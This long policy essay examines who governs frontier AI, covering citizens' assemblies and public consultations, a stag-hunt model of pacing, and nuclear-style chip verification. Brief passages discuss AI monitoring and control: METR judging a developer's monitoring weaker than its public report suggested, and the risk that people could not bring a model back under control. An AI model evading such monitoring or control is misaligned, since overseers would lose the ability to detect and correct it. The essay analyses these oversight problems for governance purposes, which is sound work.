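Executives made most of the decisions that changed what companies did in 2026. Amodei and his colleagues chose the length of Anthropic's delay, and OpenAI's leaders decided when to stop training and when to restart it. Employees had some influence through the July letter, although almost a quarter of the signatories recorded that month did not give their names. Officials decided on the June order and the export restrictions. Members of the public could sign the statements of 2023 and 2025, and some have taken part in citizens' assemblies on AI, but no assembly appears to have had a say in any of these decisions. Altman and Brockman wrote that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, but did not explain how society would decide. OpenAI's leaders had written much the same in 2023, also without explaining how.

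The companies have become more open about some things. OpenAI had tracked its losses privately since at least 2019. Pachocki said that publishing them would help competitors, but that shared safety measures were now too urgent to wait. He and Kaplan both disclosed information that a rival could use, which makes their interest in a common limit more believable. The other leading developers have not joined this exchange.

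METR's review revealed a more serious gap. Anthropic had withheld some examples from the public version of its risk report, and after seeing them METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. There are good reasons to withhold some details, such as instructions for evading a safeguard. But people who read only the public report would have been too confident in the monitoring, and they learned of the problem because an outside organisation had seen the withheld examples.

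The American government has been at least as secretive. It never publicly defined the danger that justified withdrawing Anthropic's models, and in early November, according to The Information, it was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Citizens would have had to infer what the government considers too dangerous to release from which models were withdrawn.

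## Citizens' assemblies and public consultation on AI

Altman and Brockman left open how society should decide how far AI may exceed human intelligence. Polls give a rough idea of what people want. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls in which between 55 and 77 per cent of American adults thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Each pollster worded the question differently, which may explain some of the spread. "Slow down" could also mean anything from a six-week delay to a ten-year ban. Polls also record what people think before they have heard the arguments.

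A citizens' assembly is meant to show what people would want if they had time to study a question. DemocracyNext's *AI Governance* reports that the OECD had counted almost 600 assemblies by November 2021, on subjects from drug policy to abortion.

### How an assembly works

In November 2025, EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, held an assembly on AI for French-speaking Switzerland. The EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the assembly step by step.

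The Swiss statistical office picked 7,000 addresses at random, and the organisers sent each one a questionnaire and an invitation to spend four days discussing AI. Of the 734 people who answered the questionnaire, 177 were interested and free on all four days. Simply drawing 40 names from those 177 would have given an unrepresentative group, because people who volunteer for this are not typical.

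| | Respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Assembly (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **University education** | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| **On the political right (8 to 10 on a scale from 0 to 10)** | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The organisers therefore weighted the draw by age, sex, education and politics. Reducing the share of graduates from 49.2 per cent in the pool to 37.5 per cent in the group, for example, requires giving each non-graduate about 1.6 times a graduate's chance of selection. But weighting corrects only for what the organisers measured. Only 2.5 per cent of the people invited ended up in the pool, and people who give up two weekends to talk about AI probably care more about it than people of the same age and education who ignored the invitation.

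On the first weekend, members heard lectures, questioned experts and two members of parliament from different parties, and talked in small groups, where facilitators try to stop a few confident people from dominating. They identified eight topics and narrowed them to five on the third day. On the last day they drafted and approved 20 proposals, editing the text together on a large screen. They asked for a federal AI office, a tax or levy on AI providers that cause lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans.

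An assembly ought to hear from experts who disagree with each other, and the Swiss one seems weak here. Marcel Salathé, from the centre that organised and partly funded it, gave the introductory lecture and spoke as an expert at the next day's hearings. One of the assembly's proposals was for lasting funding for AI research, and it listed EPFL as the first example. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and Swiss people in the survey trusted universities with AI far more than companies, so the proposal may well have been the members' own idea. It would be more convincing if they had also heard from someone who wanted such research to slow down.

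The last step is an official response. Some governments promise in advance to answer every recommendation. No government did so here, and the organisers offered the proposals only as a basis for further discussion.

### Whether deliberation changes minds

Some of the best evidence comes from America in One Room, a September 2019 experiment on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. It was a deliberative poll, a method invented by James Fishkin of Stanford University. Participants prepare and discuss much as they would in a citizens' assembly, but they answer a questionnaire before and after instead of agreeing on recommendations. More than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend reading balanced briefings, talking in moderated groups and questioning experts with opposing views. A control group of 844 people answered the same questions but did not attend.

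Fishkin, Siu and colleagues reported in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (2021) that participants' policy views became much less polarised and that Democrats and Republicans came to dislike each other less. In one of the largest changes, support among Republican participants for forcing undocumented immigrants to return to their home countries fell from 79 to 40 per cent, according to Colorado Politics (2026). Even if only 150 Republicans took part, chance would rarely produce a change of more than about 11 points.

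The control group matters because some extreme views soften without any discussion. People who give an extreme answer one week often give a milder one the next, since any answer depends partly on chance. *Beyond Polarization* (2026), an analysis of deliberative polls, measures softening by how far people with extreme views move toward the group's average. Without a control group, a researcher could easily mistake movement due to chance for persuasion.

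The main limit is that participants eventually went back to their old views, although they remained more likely to take part in civic life (PolicyEd, 2022). A follow-up survey about a year later also found differences in how they had voted. The return to old views weakens the case for deliberation as a cure for polarisation, but it matters less for an assembly, whose purpose is to produce a considered recommendation at a particular time.

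*The Impact of Citizens’ Assemblies on Democratic Resilience* compared 435 Germans who attended assemblies alongside their members of parliament to 2,748 people from the same six districts, and found that the assemblies substantially increased trust in politics and willingness to take part in it. *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations* (2025) compared 22 such bodies and found that members reasoned better when the organisers both began with group-building exercises and allowed plenty of time.

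None of this shows that an assembly reaches the right answer, since there is no agreed way to score an assembly on questions about values. The evidence on AI is also thin. On average, the Swiss members reported a more favourable view of AI at the end than at the start, but there was no control group. Self-reports are also unreliable. In two Finnish experiments, participants often failed to notice that their opinions had changed, especially when they had become more extreme.

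### GM Nation: a debate open to everyone

In 2003 the British government paid for a national debate, called GM Nation?, before deciding whether farmers could grow genetically modified crops commercially. It cost about £500,000 and ran for six weeks that summer. An independent board held six regional launch meetings, and councils and local groups organised hundreds more, bringing the total to an estimated 675. Anyone could attend. The organisers received some 37,000 feedback forms, in which 54 per cent of respondents said they never wanted to see GM crops grown in Britain and 93 per cent said they thought profit drove the technology more than the public interest did.

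The board had expected people with strong views to dominate the open meetings, so it also recruited 77 people who were not already involved in the issue. They met twice in small groups, two weeks apart, and read about the subject in between. They began with milder views and became more worried about the risks as they learned more, although they also accepted that some uses, such as those in medicine, might be beneficial. The board took this as a sign that the open meetings had not misrepresented the wider public.

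The official evaluators, led by Tom Horlick-Jones, disagreed. In *A Deliberative Future?* (2004), they compared the feedback forms with a representative survey of 1,363 people, in which 36 per cent opposed GM food, 13 per cent supported it and 39 per cent did neither. The British public was uneasy, but much less decided than the people who had come to the meetings. A random sample of that size is accurate to within about three percentage points, whereas the 37,000 forms from volunteers could be wrong by any amount, however many were collected.

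The evaluators also found that the debate was rushed and underfunded. It ended just before the government published its review of the science, and months before the results of large farm trials. Even so, they thought the debate was a worthwhile experiment.

In March 2004 ministers decided that there was no scientific case for a general ban on GM crops. They approved one variety of maize, with conditions, and opposed the beet and oilseed rape that had done badly in the farm trials. The trial results explain these decisions better than the debate does. Three weeks later Bayer, which owned the maize, abandoned it because the conditions made it unprofitable. The people who wanted no GM crops therefore got that outcome, but the responses they had written on the forms did not cause it.

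### What AI companies have asked the public

An AI company's employees usually write the rules for how its models behave, out of public view, as Siu pointed out in *Let the Public Govern AI* (2025). Since 2022, three companies have experimented with consulting people outside the company. Many of the figures in this table come from *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (August 2026), by the Yale political theorist Hélène Landemore.

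| Exercise | Who took part | Known effect on products or rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Meta, forum on bullying in virtual reality, 2022** | Nearly 6,500 people in 32 countries | None |
| **Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, 2023** | About 1,000 Americans | One principle added to the rules for Claude |
| **OpenAI, Democratic Inputs grants, 2023** | Ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants | None |
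| **Meta, two forums on generative AI, 2023 and 2024** | More than 1,000 people each | None |
| **OpenAI, survey on its Model Spec, 2025** | More than 1,000 people worldwide | Some changes to the Model Spec |
| **Anthropic, interviews by an AI system, 2025** | Nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries | None |

Anthropic trains its Claude models to follow a set of principles it calls a constitution. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to find out what ordinary Americans would put in one. People submitted short statements online and voted on one another's. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into principles, trained an experimental model on them, and compared it with a model trained on the company's own constitution. The two models did equally well in mathematics and language, and the one trained on the public's principles showed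 less social bias.

Landemore regards this as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make its rules more legitimate. The evidence is weak because it comes from one experiment with a small model, and the researchers decided how to turn the statements into principles.

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on respecting the rights of disabled people, taken from this experiment. However, the company replaced the constitution in January 2026. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote the new one with advice from a few outside experts and the model itself, but not from the public.

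OpenAI gave ten grants of $100,000 each for prototypes of ways to consult the public. Landemore, who advised the programme, says it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could support. The company's survey two years later had more effect. OpenAI asked people to judge possible answers from its models and compared their judgements with its Model Spec. Where the two differed, it revised the document in some places and kept its own rule in others.

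Both changes were therefore real but small, and each company chose which advice to take. Meta's forums, which Stanford helped run, were more deliberative because participants discussed the issues in small groups online. Kris Rose, who used to do this work at Meta, reports in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026) that it has grown into a joint effort by several companies.

### Public assemblies and consultations, 2024 to 2026

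The exercises run outside companies have so far produced recommendations. In Ireland, a citizens' jury of 24 people met from September to December 2024 and made 25 recommendations on AI in health care, including strong legislation, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector* (2025). Rose mentions similar panels in Snohomish, Washington, and in Utah.

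California tried a much larger consultation from 7 May to 2 July 2026, when any resident could answer a questionnaire on a state website called Engaged California. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom launches Engaged California statewide for the first time* (2026), officials would then choose a smaller group, reflecting the state's workforce, to discuss the ideas live. Open sign-up has the same weakness as the meetings in GM Nation, and the smaller group is a sensible remedy.

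*Newsom Releases First-in-the-Nation Report on Californians' AI Priorities* (2026) summarises the results, which the governor published on 13 October. The most popular ideas were holding AI companies accountable for harm, protecting people and the environment from AI's demand for resources, and setting rules for where and how AI can be used safely. The announcement did not give the number of participants or separate responses to the open questionnaire from the views of the selected group. The governor's office says the findings "will help guide" policy, but they had not changed any rules by 13 October.

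Several other assemblies exist only as proposals. An Irish parliamentary committee's first report included a national assembly on AI among its 85 recommendations (Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*). In June 2026 the committee's vice-chair, a member of one of the governing parties, was still urging the government to set it up (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a report calling for a permanent assembly for Britain. A campaign called the Citizens' Track on AI is trying to bring citizens' deliberation into the United Nations' talks on governing AI. A Global Citizens' Assembly was already being set up in 2025, but it was to begin with climate change (Patel and Wilson's *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly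 Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, 2025).

### Landemore's global consultation

Landemore would ideally hold assemblies in as many countries as possible, followed by a global one, but she thinks there may not be time. She therefore proposes three tiers, each slower and more thorough than the last.

In the first of three tiers, AI companies would use their own chatbots to ask people everywhere what they want the technology to do, what it must never do and who should govern it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly a billion monthly users, and no government can reach so many people at once. Models would combine the answers into an interim constitution within months and report where regions disagreed. In the second tier, people would discuss and correct that draft together online, with AI facilitators. The third would consist of local and national assemblies, with referendums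 where possible, followed by a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the earlier versions.

The result would not be law. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but governments and campaigners still cite against violators. She adds that countries refusing to take part might lose access to joint safety research or chips, but no group of states has agreed to impose such penalties.

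The plan's best feature is that it would produce something useful even if time ran out. Its weakest point is the first tier, which would repeat GM Nation's mistake of letting participants select themselves, on a much larger scale. The billion chatbot users who choose to answer may differ substantially from the several billion people who don't use these products. Landemore concedes this but replies that men alone wrote most early democratic constitutions and later generations corrected the exclusion. Those corrections took a century or more in many countries, however, and she expects AI to advance far faster. A random sample of a few thousand people in each region, including non-users, would give a more accurate first draft, though it would attract less publicity than asking everybody.

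### Pacing AI as a stag hunt

A month later, Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, proposed using an assembly for a different purpose, to help rivals trust each other. Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first digital minister. Responding to the companies' pledges to pace their work, they argued that companies and governments are in a stag hunt, not a prisoner's dilemma. In this game, based on a story by Rousseau, hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any of them can leave to catch a hare, which is a smaller but certain meal. All of them prefer the stag, but a hunter who expects the others to leave will go after a hare.

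The numbers in this table are invented. "Pace" means developing AI slowly enough to make it safe. The first number in each pair is A's result.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A does better by pacing too (4 against 3). If B races, A does better by racing (2 against 0). Everything depends on what A expects. Let p be the probability A gives to B's pacing. On average,

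pacing yields 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p

racing yields 3p + 2(1 − p) = p + 2

If p is A's confidence that B will pace, pacing is better for A when 4p is greater than p + 2, which means p must be greater than two thirds. At 60 per cent confidence, racing yields 2.6 and pacing 2.4, so A races even though both sides would prefer to pace together. At 70 per cent, pacing yields 2.8 and racing 2.7, so A paces. B makes the same calculation about A, so each must also believe that the other trusts it.

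Landemore and Tang conclude that rivals need assurance more than coercion. They want verification and a witness whom all sides believe. They think evaluators hired by the companies can do some of the verification but cannot reassure a rival government, because they work for the companies, which also define the risk thresholds. They propose that this witness be a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of companies and national governments.

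The usefulness of such a witness depends on how often it would be fooled. Suppose A starts out 50 per cent confident that B is pacing, and the witness clears nine in ten rivals that are pacing. If it also clears one in ten rivals that are racing, a favourable report raises A's confidence to 90 per cent, and A paces. If it clears six in ten racing rivals, A's confidence rises only to 60 per cent, and A still races. On these numbers, the witness helps only if it clears fewer than 45 per cent of racing rivals.

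A group of ordinary people could not meet that standard alone, because they cannot tell from a company's records whether it is secretly training a model. They would have to rely on technical inspectors. They might add confidence that nobody had bribed or pressured the inspectors, or told them what to leave out. That would be useful, but less so than the inspection itself. The assembly would also need members from China and the United States who could speak freely and whom neither government had picked. It is hard to see how the organisers could guarantee this without the cooperation of both governments.

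The argument also fails if the payoffs are wrong. If A thinks racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing yields 3p + 2, which is more than the 4p from pacing for any value of p. This is the prisoner's dilemma again, and even a witness who proves that B is pacing cannot change A's mind. Hendrix reports that President Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins", which suggests a payoff much closer to 5 than to 3. For governments, as for companies, assurance that a rival is pacing is enough only if they already take the danger seriously.

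Verification can also reduce the harm from trusting a rival who cheats. If early detection lets A catch up, so that pacing alone yields 1 instead of 0, A needs only 50 per cent confidence that B will pace too.

### Whether an assembly could handle the subject

Assemblies are slow, but this rules them out only for urgent decisions. California took five months to get from its questionnaire to a report, while the American government withdrew two of Anthropic's models in a day, too quickly to consult any assembly about the order. Permanent assemblies would save the months it takes to recruit and train members, and any assembly can settle principles before a crisis.

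Lay people's lack of expertise is a smaller problem than it appears if they have time to learn. The review board in Cambridge, Massachusetts, came to understand the dispute over recombinant DNA in about four months. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes a council of 100 representative Americans who would study AI for three months and then serve for two years. They would choose three constitutions for AI models from a pool instead of drafting their own, which requires less technical knowledge. But experts in government and the AI industry would compile the council's training materials, so AI companies would help teach the people who judge their work. Critics of the companies should have an equal share in writing those materials.

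Some of the relevant facts are secret, and an assembly of randomly chosen people cannot easily keep secrets. METR changed its view of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public, so an assembly with only public documents could be badly misled. Members could question evaluators who had seen the secret material, and the evaluators could give their overall judgement without revealing the details, as METR did. But members would have to trust some answers without being able to check them, and a company that can redact the evaluators' reports could still keep the most important facts from the assembly.

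Whoever frames the question can strongly influence the answer. California's questionnaire, Engaged California's *Impact of AI on work* (2026), was about jobs, yet the most popular ideas concerned liability, the environment and safety, so participants can go beyond a narrow question if they are free to write what they like. The Swiss members chose their own topics, but none of the five was about losing control of AI, although 63 per cent of people in the preliminary survey were very or extremely worried about systems becoming too powerful or uncontrollable. The members did ask, in their preamble, for limits on AI's power to decide by itself. It is impossible to know whether they thought the danger remote or had heard little about it. Organisers could reduce this doubt by letting opposing groups approve the question and each choose some of the witnesses.

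Almost no assembly can force anyone to act. Participants in a 2023 deliberative poll did not vote at the end because they had no political authority, according to an observer writing in Democracy Journal (*Can We Deliberate Please*). Public support alone does not compel action either. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Mackenzie Austin (2026) cites a poll in which 86 per cent of Americans backed independent safety standards even if these slowed AI down, and complains that executives and officials are still deciding the matter in private meetings.

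The results of earlier assemblies depended heavily on what politicians had committed to do. Ireland's parliament sent an assembly's recommendation on abortion to a referendum, and 66 per cent of voters approved the change in 2018. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the climate proposals of 150 citizens "without filter", then rejected some, and his government weakened others. The drawback of giving an assembly the final word is that voters cannot remove its members. A law requiring the government to answer each recommendation publicly by a fixed date, or to put the main ones to a referendum, seems a better compromise.

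Critics of this approach argue that it focuses on the wrong people. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* suggests that researchers should study the lasting publics that shape collective behaviour instead of small groups chosen by lot. The 40 members of an assembly may change their minds while everyone outside keeps the same views. Research described in *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) partly answers this criticism, because it found that sending an assembly's findings to voters can improve their knowledge too.

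### When AI writes the summary

Large consultations increasingly rely on AI to read the replies. California is using it to turn public comments into policy recommendations, according to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*. Micah Weinberg (2026), in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, thinks AI could let tens of thousands of people deliberate instead of dozens. But he warns that automatic summaries tend to lose unusual views and make people sound more united than they are. In his example, 10,000 people comment on a transport plan and 200 are worried about one immigrant neighbourhood. The summary might put their concern under "community impact" or leave it out.

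A human check would catch many such omissions with little effort. If 2 per cent of the comments raise a concern, someone who reads 150 at random has a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Such a check could easily miss a concern that only five people raised, so Micah Weinberg also wants participants to see how the software classified their comments and to be able to correct it. He would bar any tool that preserves minority views less well than human readers do.

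The problem is worse when the subject is AI and the software belongs to a company with an interest in the result. Landemore cites an *Economist* investigation that compared 25 leading models with survey data from 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average person's, and sometimes more secular or individualist values than any society's. Landemore suggests having several companies' models debate the summary to create a record of their disagreements. This would expose some errors, but not a bias that all the models share. Human readers from different countries would be a better safeguard.

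### Leaving diagnosis to experts

Rose suggests one way to divide the work between the public and experts. The public would set values and priorities, and experts would work out how to put them into practice.

| Task | Who does it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| **Decide how much risk is acceptable, and for what benefit** | An assembly | This is a choice between values, and there is time to make it carefully |
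| **Find out why a model misbehaved** | Experts | The work is urgent and specialised, and the details may be an information hazard |
| **Respond to an emergency** | Officials, within limits an assembly has set in advance | Someone has to act within hours |
| **Review what companies and officials did** | An assembly, with evidence from experts | Members can compare the conduct with the limits they set |

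This arrangement answers the objections about speed and expertise. It resembles Alvin Weinberg's advice to let scientists settle the questions that science can answer and leave choices between values to politics. It also makes an assembly more useful than a one-off consultation, because somebody would later check whether the limits had been kept.

However, the first two tasks overlap. Suppose an assembly decides that society should accept no more than a one in 100,000 chance a year of a catastrophe caused by AI. Experts would then have to say whether a new model meets that limit, which METR's review of Anthropic suggests they cannot yet do. The assembly would therefore also have to decide what happens when nobody knows whether a model meets the limit, especially whether a company must show that its model is safe before using it or officials must show that it is dangerous before stopping it.

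## How far the nuclear and biological precedents apply to AI

If a society limits AI, someone has to check that companies and governments comply. People who design such checks often borrow from those used for older technologies. In 2023, for example, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) mentions this and many other nuclear-inspired ideas. A borrowed design is likely to work only if AI shares the features that made the original work.

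### Nuclear weapons, biology and AI side by side

The nuclear and biology columns of this table rely mainly on Harris, who compared dual-use technologies for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences around 2015. The AI column relies on more recent work.

| | Nuclear weapons | Biology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Scarce physical input** | Enriched uranium or plutonium | None; laboratories in many countries hold dangerous germs | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
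| **Cost of entry** | A costly national programme | Falling for altered germs, still high for an effective weapon | Very high for the best models, low for running a published one |
| **Who develops it** | Mainly governments | Universities, companies and governments | Mainly private companies |
| **Distinguishability** | Low until the last steps towards a bomb | Low | Low |
| **Visible past disaster** | Hiroshima and Nagasaki | Natural pandemics and laboratory escapes, but no attack on that scale | None on that scale |
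| **Ease of copying** | Hard, because every bomb needs its own material | Easy, because germs multiply | Very easy, because a model is a file |
| **What inspectors can check** | Material, plants and radioactive traces | Equipment and records, which rarely settle the purpose | Chips, data centres and whatever records a company opens |

Harris ranked the technologies by how easily governments can control them. Nuclear technology was the easiest. Information technology was the hardest, because most cyber weapons need no special material and anyone with a computer can try to make one. Biology came in between, though it may be getting harder to control. Issues in Science and Technology's *Governance of the Inconceivable* reports that in February 2022 a community laboratory in New York began selling engineered loops of DNA for $20 on Etsy, a website for handicrafts. The loops were harmless, and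 Etsy took the shop down a week later.

AI is software, but training a leading model takes a great many specialised chips, which few firms can make, so at that stage AI has something in common with nuclear technology. Once somebody publishes the finished model, it is more like a cyber weapon. People who find the nuclear analogy helpful tend to have training in mind, while its critics are usually thinking about what happens afterwards.

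The row on past disasters may matter as much as the technical rows. Harris concluded that governments restrict their own use of a technology only when the stakes are high enough, and that so far human lives have counted most. Cyberattacks have shut down Estonian banking services and wrecked Iranian centrifuges without killing anyone, and governments have made little effort to ban cyberweapons. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 also killed nobody. Scientists agreed on restraint over mirror life before any disaster, but they had very little to give up.

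Threats of retaliation are also less useful outside the nuclear field. Harris, Acton and Lin, in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, point out that it is often hard to tell who launched a biological or cyber attack, so the attacker may not fear punishment. A criminal who misuses a published AI model would be similarly hard to identify.

### Inspections that reveal too little or too much

An arms control agreement has to give each side enough information to detect cheating, but not so much that inspectors learn secrets unrelated to the agreement. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that two features of a technology determine how hard it is to meet both requirements.

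One factor is distinguishability, which is judged by whether the military version of a technology looks different from the civilian one, whether engineers develop it differently, whether armed forces deploy it differently, and how quickly someone could convert one into the other. The harder it is to tell the two apart, the more closely inspectors have to look.

The other feature is integration, meaning how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors who examine a widely used technology may discover trade secrets from many industries or weaknesses in other weapons, while those who visit a nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks or car factories.

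| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to agreement (long-range missiles since 1970) | States watch from outside or restrict inspections (warships, aircraft) |
| **Hard to tell apart** | States need intrusive inspections but can tolerate them (nuclear technology) | A "dead zone", where states reject most agreements (cyber weapons, satellites since 1970) |

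Technologies can move between these categories. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles. The Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for its missiles and its space programme, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet government refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and were launched from well-known sites. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

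Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. By the late 1970s, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also be used to sabotage it, and armies and businesses both depended on satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a complete ban, and that the inspections that might help would reveal too much.

Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies, some of which they divided into periods. They placed five in the dead zone. Of these, only biology is covered by an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. Military and civilian nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, but nuclear technology has few uses. In 1967 West German officials feared that Soviet inspectors would steal the secrets of their nuclear industry, but they expressed no fear for the rest of their defences.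 West Germany later accepted inspections.

The theory explains less about biology than it seems to. Vaynman and Volpe give chemical and biological technology the same scores, rating both as having few military uses, many civilian ones, and little to distinguish the two. Yet they put biology in the dead zone and chemistry in the box where states can tolerate inspections. They attribute the difference to the narrow role of chemical weapons in armed forces, but they say biological weapons have a narrow role too. A better explanation may be that a chemical arsenal requires storing tonnes of material and a biological one does not. If so, inspections also depend on how much material or equipment a state needs in order to cheat, and training a leading AI model takes a lot of chips.

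Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone because a military system will probably look like a civilian one, and any sign of its purpose will be hidden in the code. A government that let foreigners read the code might expose other weapons and commercial products. Project Ploughshares' *The dilemma of dual-use AI* adds that private developers do not design with military uses in mind, which makes misuse harder for arms control experts to anticipate.

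This account is convincing about why governments will struggle to limit military uses of AI, but less so about frontier AI in general. Vaynman and Volpe's data excludes technologies that only improve other weapons, and they describe AI as largely that kind of technology, so they are extrapolating when they apply their findings to AI. Their test also depends on whether inspectors can tell military uses from civilian ones, but many proposals to pace AI would limit every very large training run, regardless of who runs it or why. Inspectors would then only have to tell large runs from small ones. The Acheson–Lilienthal consultants took the same approach in 1946 when they proposed banning national enrichment plants, whatever their purpose.

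As an alternative, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. Governments might, for example, agree not to use AI against hospitals, without restricting each other's models. The drawback, Vaynman and Volpe say, is that nobody can respond until the damage is done. Governments might accept that for cyberattacks, but a late response would not help if people could not bring a model back under control.

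### An atomic energy agency for AI

An agency like the IAEA needs something to count. Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) reviewed how well nuclear inspections had worked and proposed counting chips. Baker did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI.

The review covered agreements on non-proliferation, on American and Russian weapons, and on nuclear tests. In each group, the strongest system in wide use had no known major failure. The IAEA's original safeguards missed secret nuclear plants in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria. The record of the stronger safeguards is encouraging but limited, because hardly any government is known to have tried to cheat under them. For 2021, the IAEA had not finished checking for undeclared activities in 60 of the 132 countries that had accepted the stronger safeguards.

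Under Baker's scheme, governments would declare where their advanced AI chips are. Manufacturers would build a mechanism into each chip, such as a log of its activity that shows any tampering. Inspectors would visit data centres to check that the chips were there and intact, and use the logs to see whether anyone had broken the rules on training. They would also look for chips diverted to secret sites.

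Counting the declared chips would be fairly easy. Suppose a country has a million chips on a register and has secretly moved 1 per cent of them. Inspectors choose serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. Their chance of finding at least one missing is

1 − 0.99^n

where n is the number of chips they ask for. With 300 chips, the chance is 95 per cent. But this works only for chips on the register. A chip that never got onto it is like the uranium Iraq did not declare, so registration would have to begin at the factory.

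Baker estimated that inspecting data centres would cost governments and industry roughly as much as nuclear inspections, or less. Secrecy is a harder problem, because companies will not let foreigners read their software. New START offers a precedent, since its inspectors counted a missile's warheads under soft covers that hid the design. A chip's log might similarly show how much computing took place without revealing the code or data. The scheme depends on such a method, which nobody had fully developed when Baker wrote.

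He also advised governments to start with a limited system and give it broad legal powers. The first nuclear safeguards covered only research reactors. After the failure in Iraq, the IAEA quickly began using powers it already had, such as sampling for radioactive traces, but changes that national parliaments had to ratify took years.

Even a complete count of chips would not show that a model is safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors take physical measurements, which other experts can check against objective standards. AI researchers have no comparable way to detect a harmful tendency before it causes harm. Methods for examining a model's internals do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept. An agency could therefore enforce a limit on a developer's computing much more easily than a requirement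 that its models be safe.

Access has improved since 2023. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is the kind of small first step Baker recommended, although it is private. Counts have become harder to interpret, because a log of pretraining alone would omit what models gain from reinforcement learning.

The nuclear precedent looks weaker than it did. New START has expired, and IAEA inspectors in Iran found traces of processed uranium at three suspected sites but could not make the government explain them fully. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil et al., 2024) treats effective enforcement as a separate requirement from robust verification. An agency for AI would also need governments willing to act on its reports.

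An agency of this kind seems worth building to verify a limit on large training runs, but governments should not rely on it to certify that the resulting models are safe.

### Where chips resemble uranium, and where they do not

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) compares making and using AI chips to mining and enriching uranium. Both need large investments and lead to products people can use safely or harmfully. Uranium and chips also each have a numerical measure of quality, which is the degree of enrichment for uranium and calculations per watt for chips.

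Chips are easier to control than nuclear technology in one respect, the number of suppliers. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *What role can compute play in AI governance* notes that each dual-use product on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Some steps in making advanced chips depend on only one to three companies. If those companies and their governments cooperate, a buyer they refuse has no other supplier.

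The nuclear comparison is much weaker once a model has been trained. A thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place, so an inspector who counts chips would find nothing wrong, whereas the theft of 8 kilograms of plutonium leaves a gap in the plant's accounts. The thief also gets the trained model without having to repeat the computing that produced it. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues themselves acknowledged this difference, and added that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they give off no radiation.

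The other difference is that training becomes cheaper. The amount of plutonium in a simple bomb depends on physics and hardly changes, but researchers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computing. Suppose a dangerous ability at first requires R times as much computing as a small group can afford, and the requirement halves every h years. Even if the group's budget never grows, it can reach that ability after

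t = h × log₂ R

years. If R is 100 and the requirement halves every year, the group needs 6.6 years. If it halves every six months, the group needs 3.3 years. These figures are invented, but they show that controls on chips buy time instead of closing the route for good. If somebody publishes or steals the weights, the group hardly has to wait at all.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) tries to get around this with a "Compute Pause Button", which would combine limits built into chips, a worldwide register of chips, and licences for buyers. Some proposals would limit a single training run to 10²⁵ calculations and require monitoring of any group of machines able to do 10²⁰ calculations a second. Such a group, running at full speed, would reach the limit in about 28 hours. Experts would lower the limit as training became more efficient.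 The European Union already lets the European Commission change the thresholds in its AI law without the full approval of the European Parliament, which makes such updates easier.

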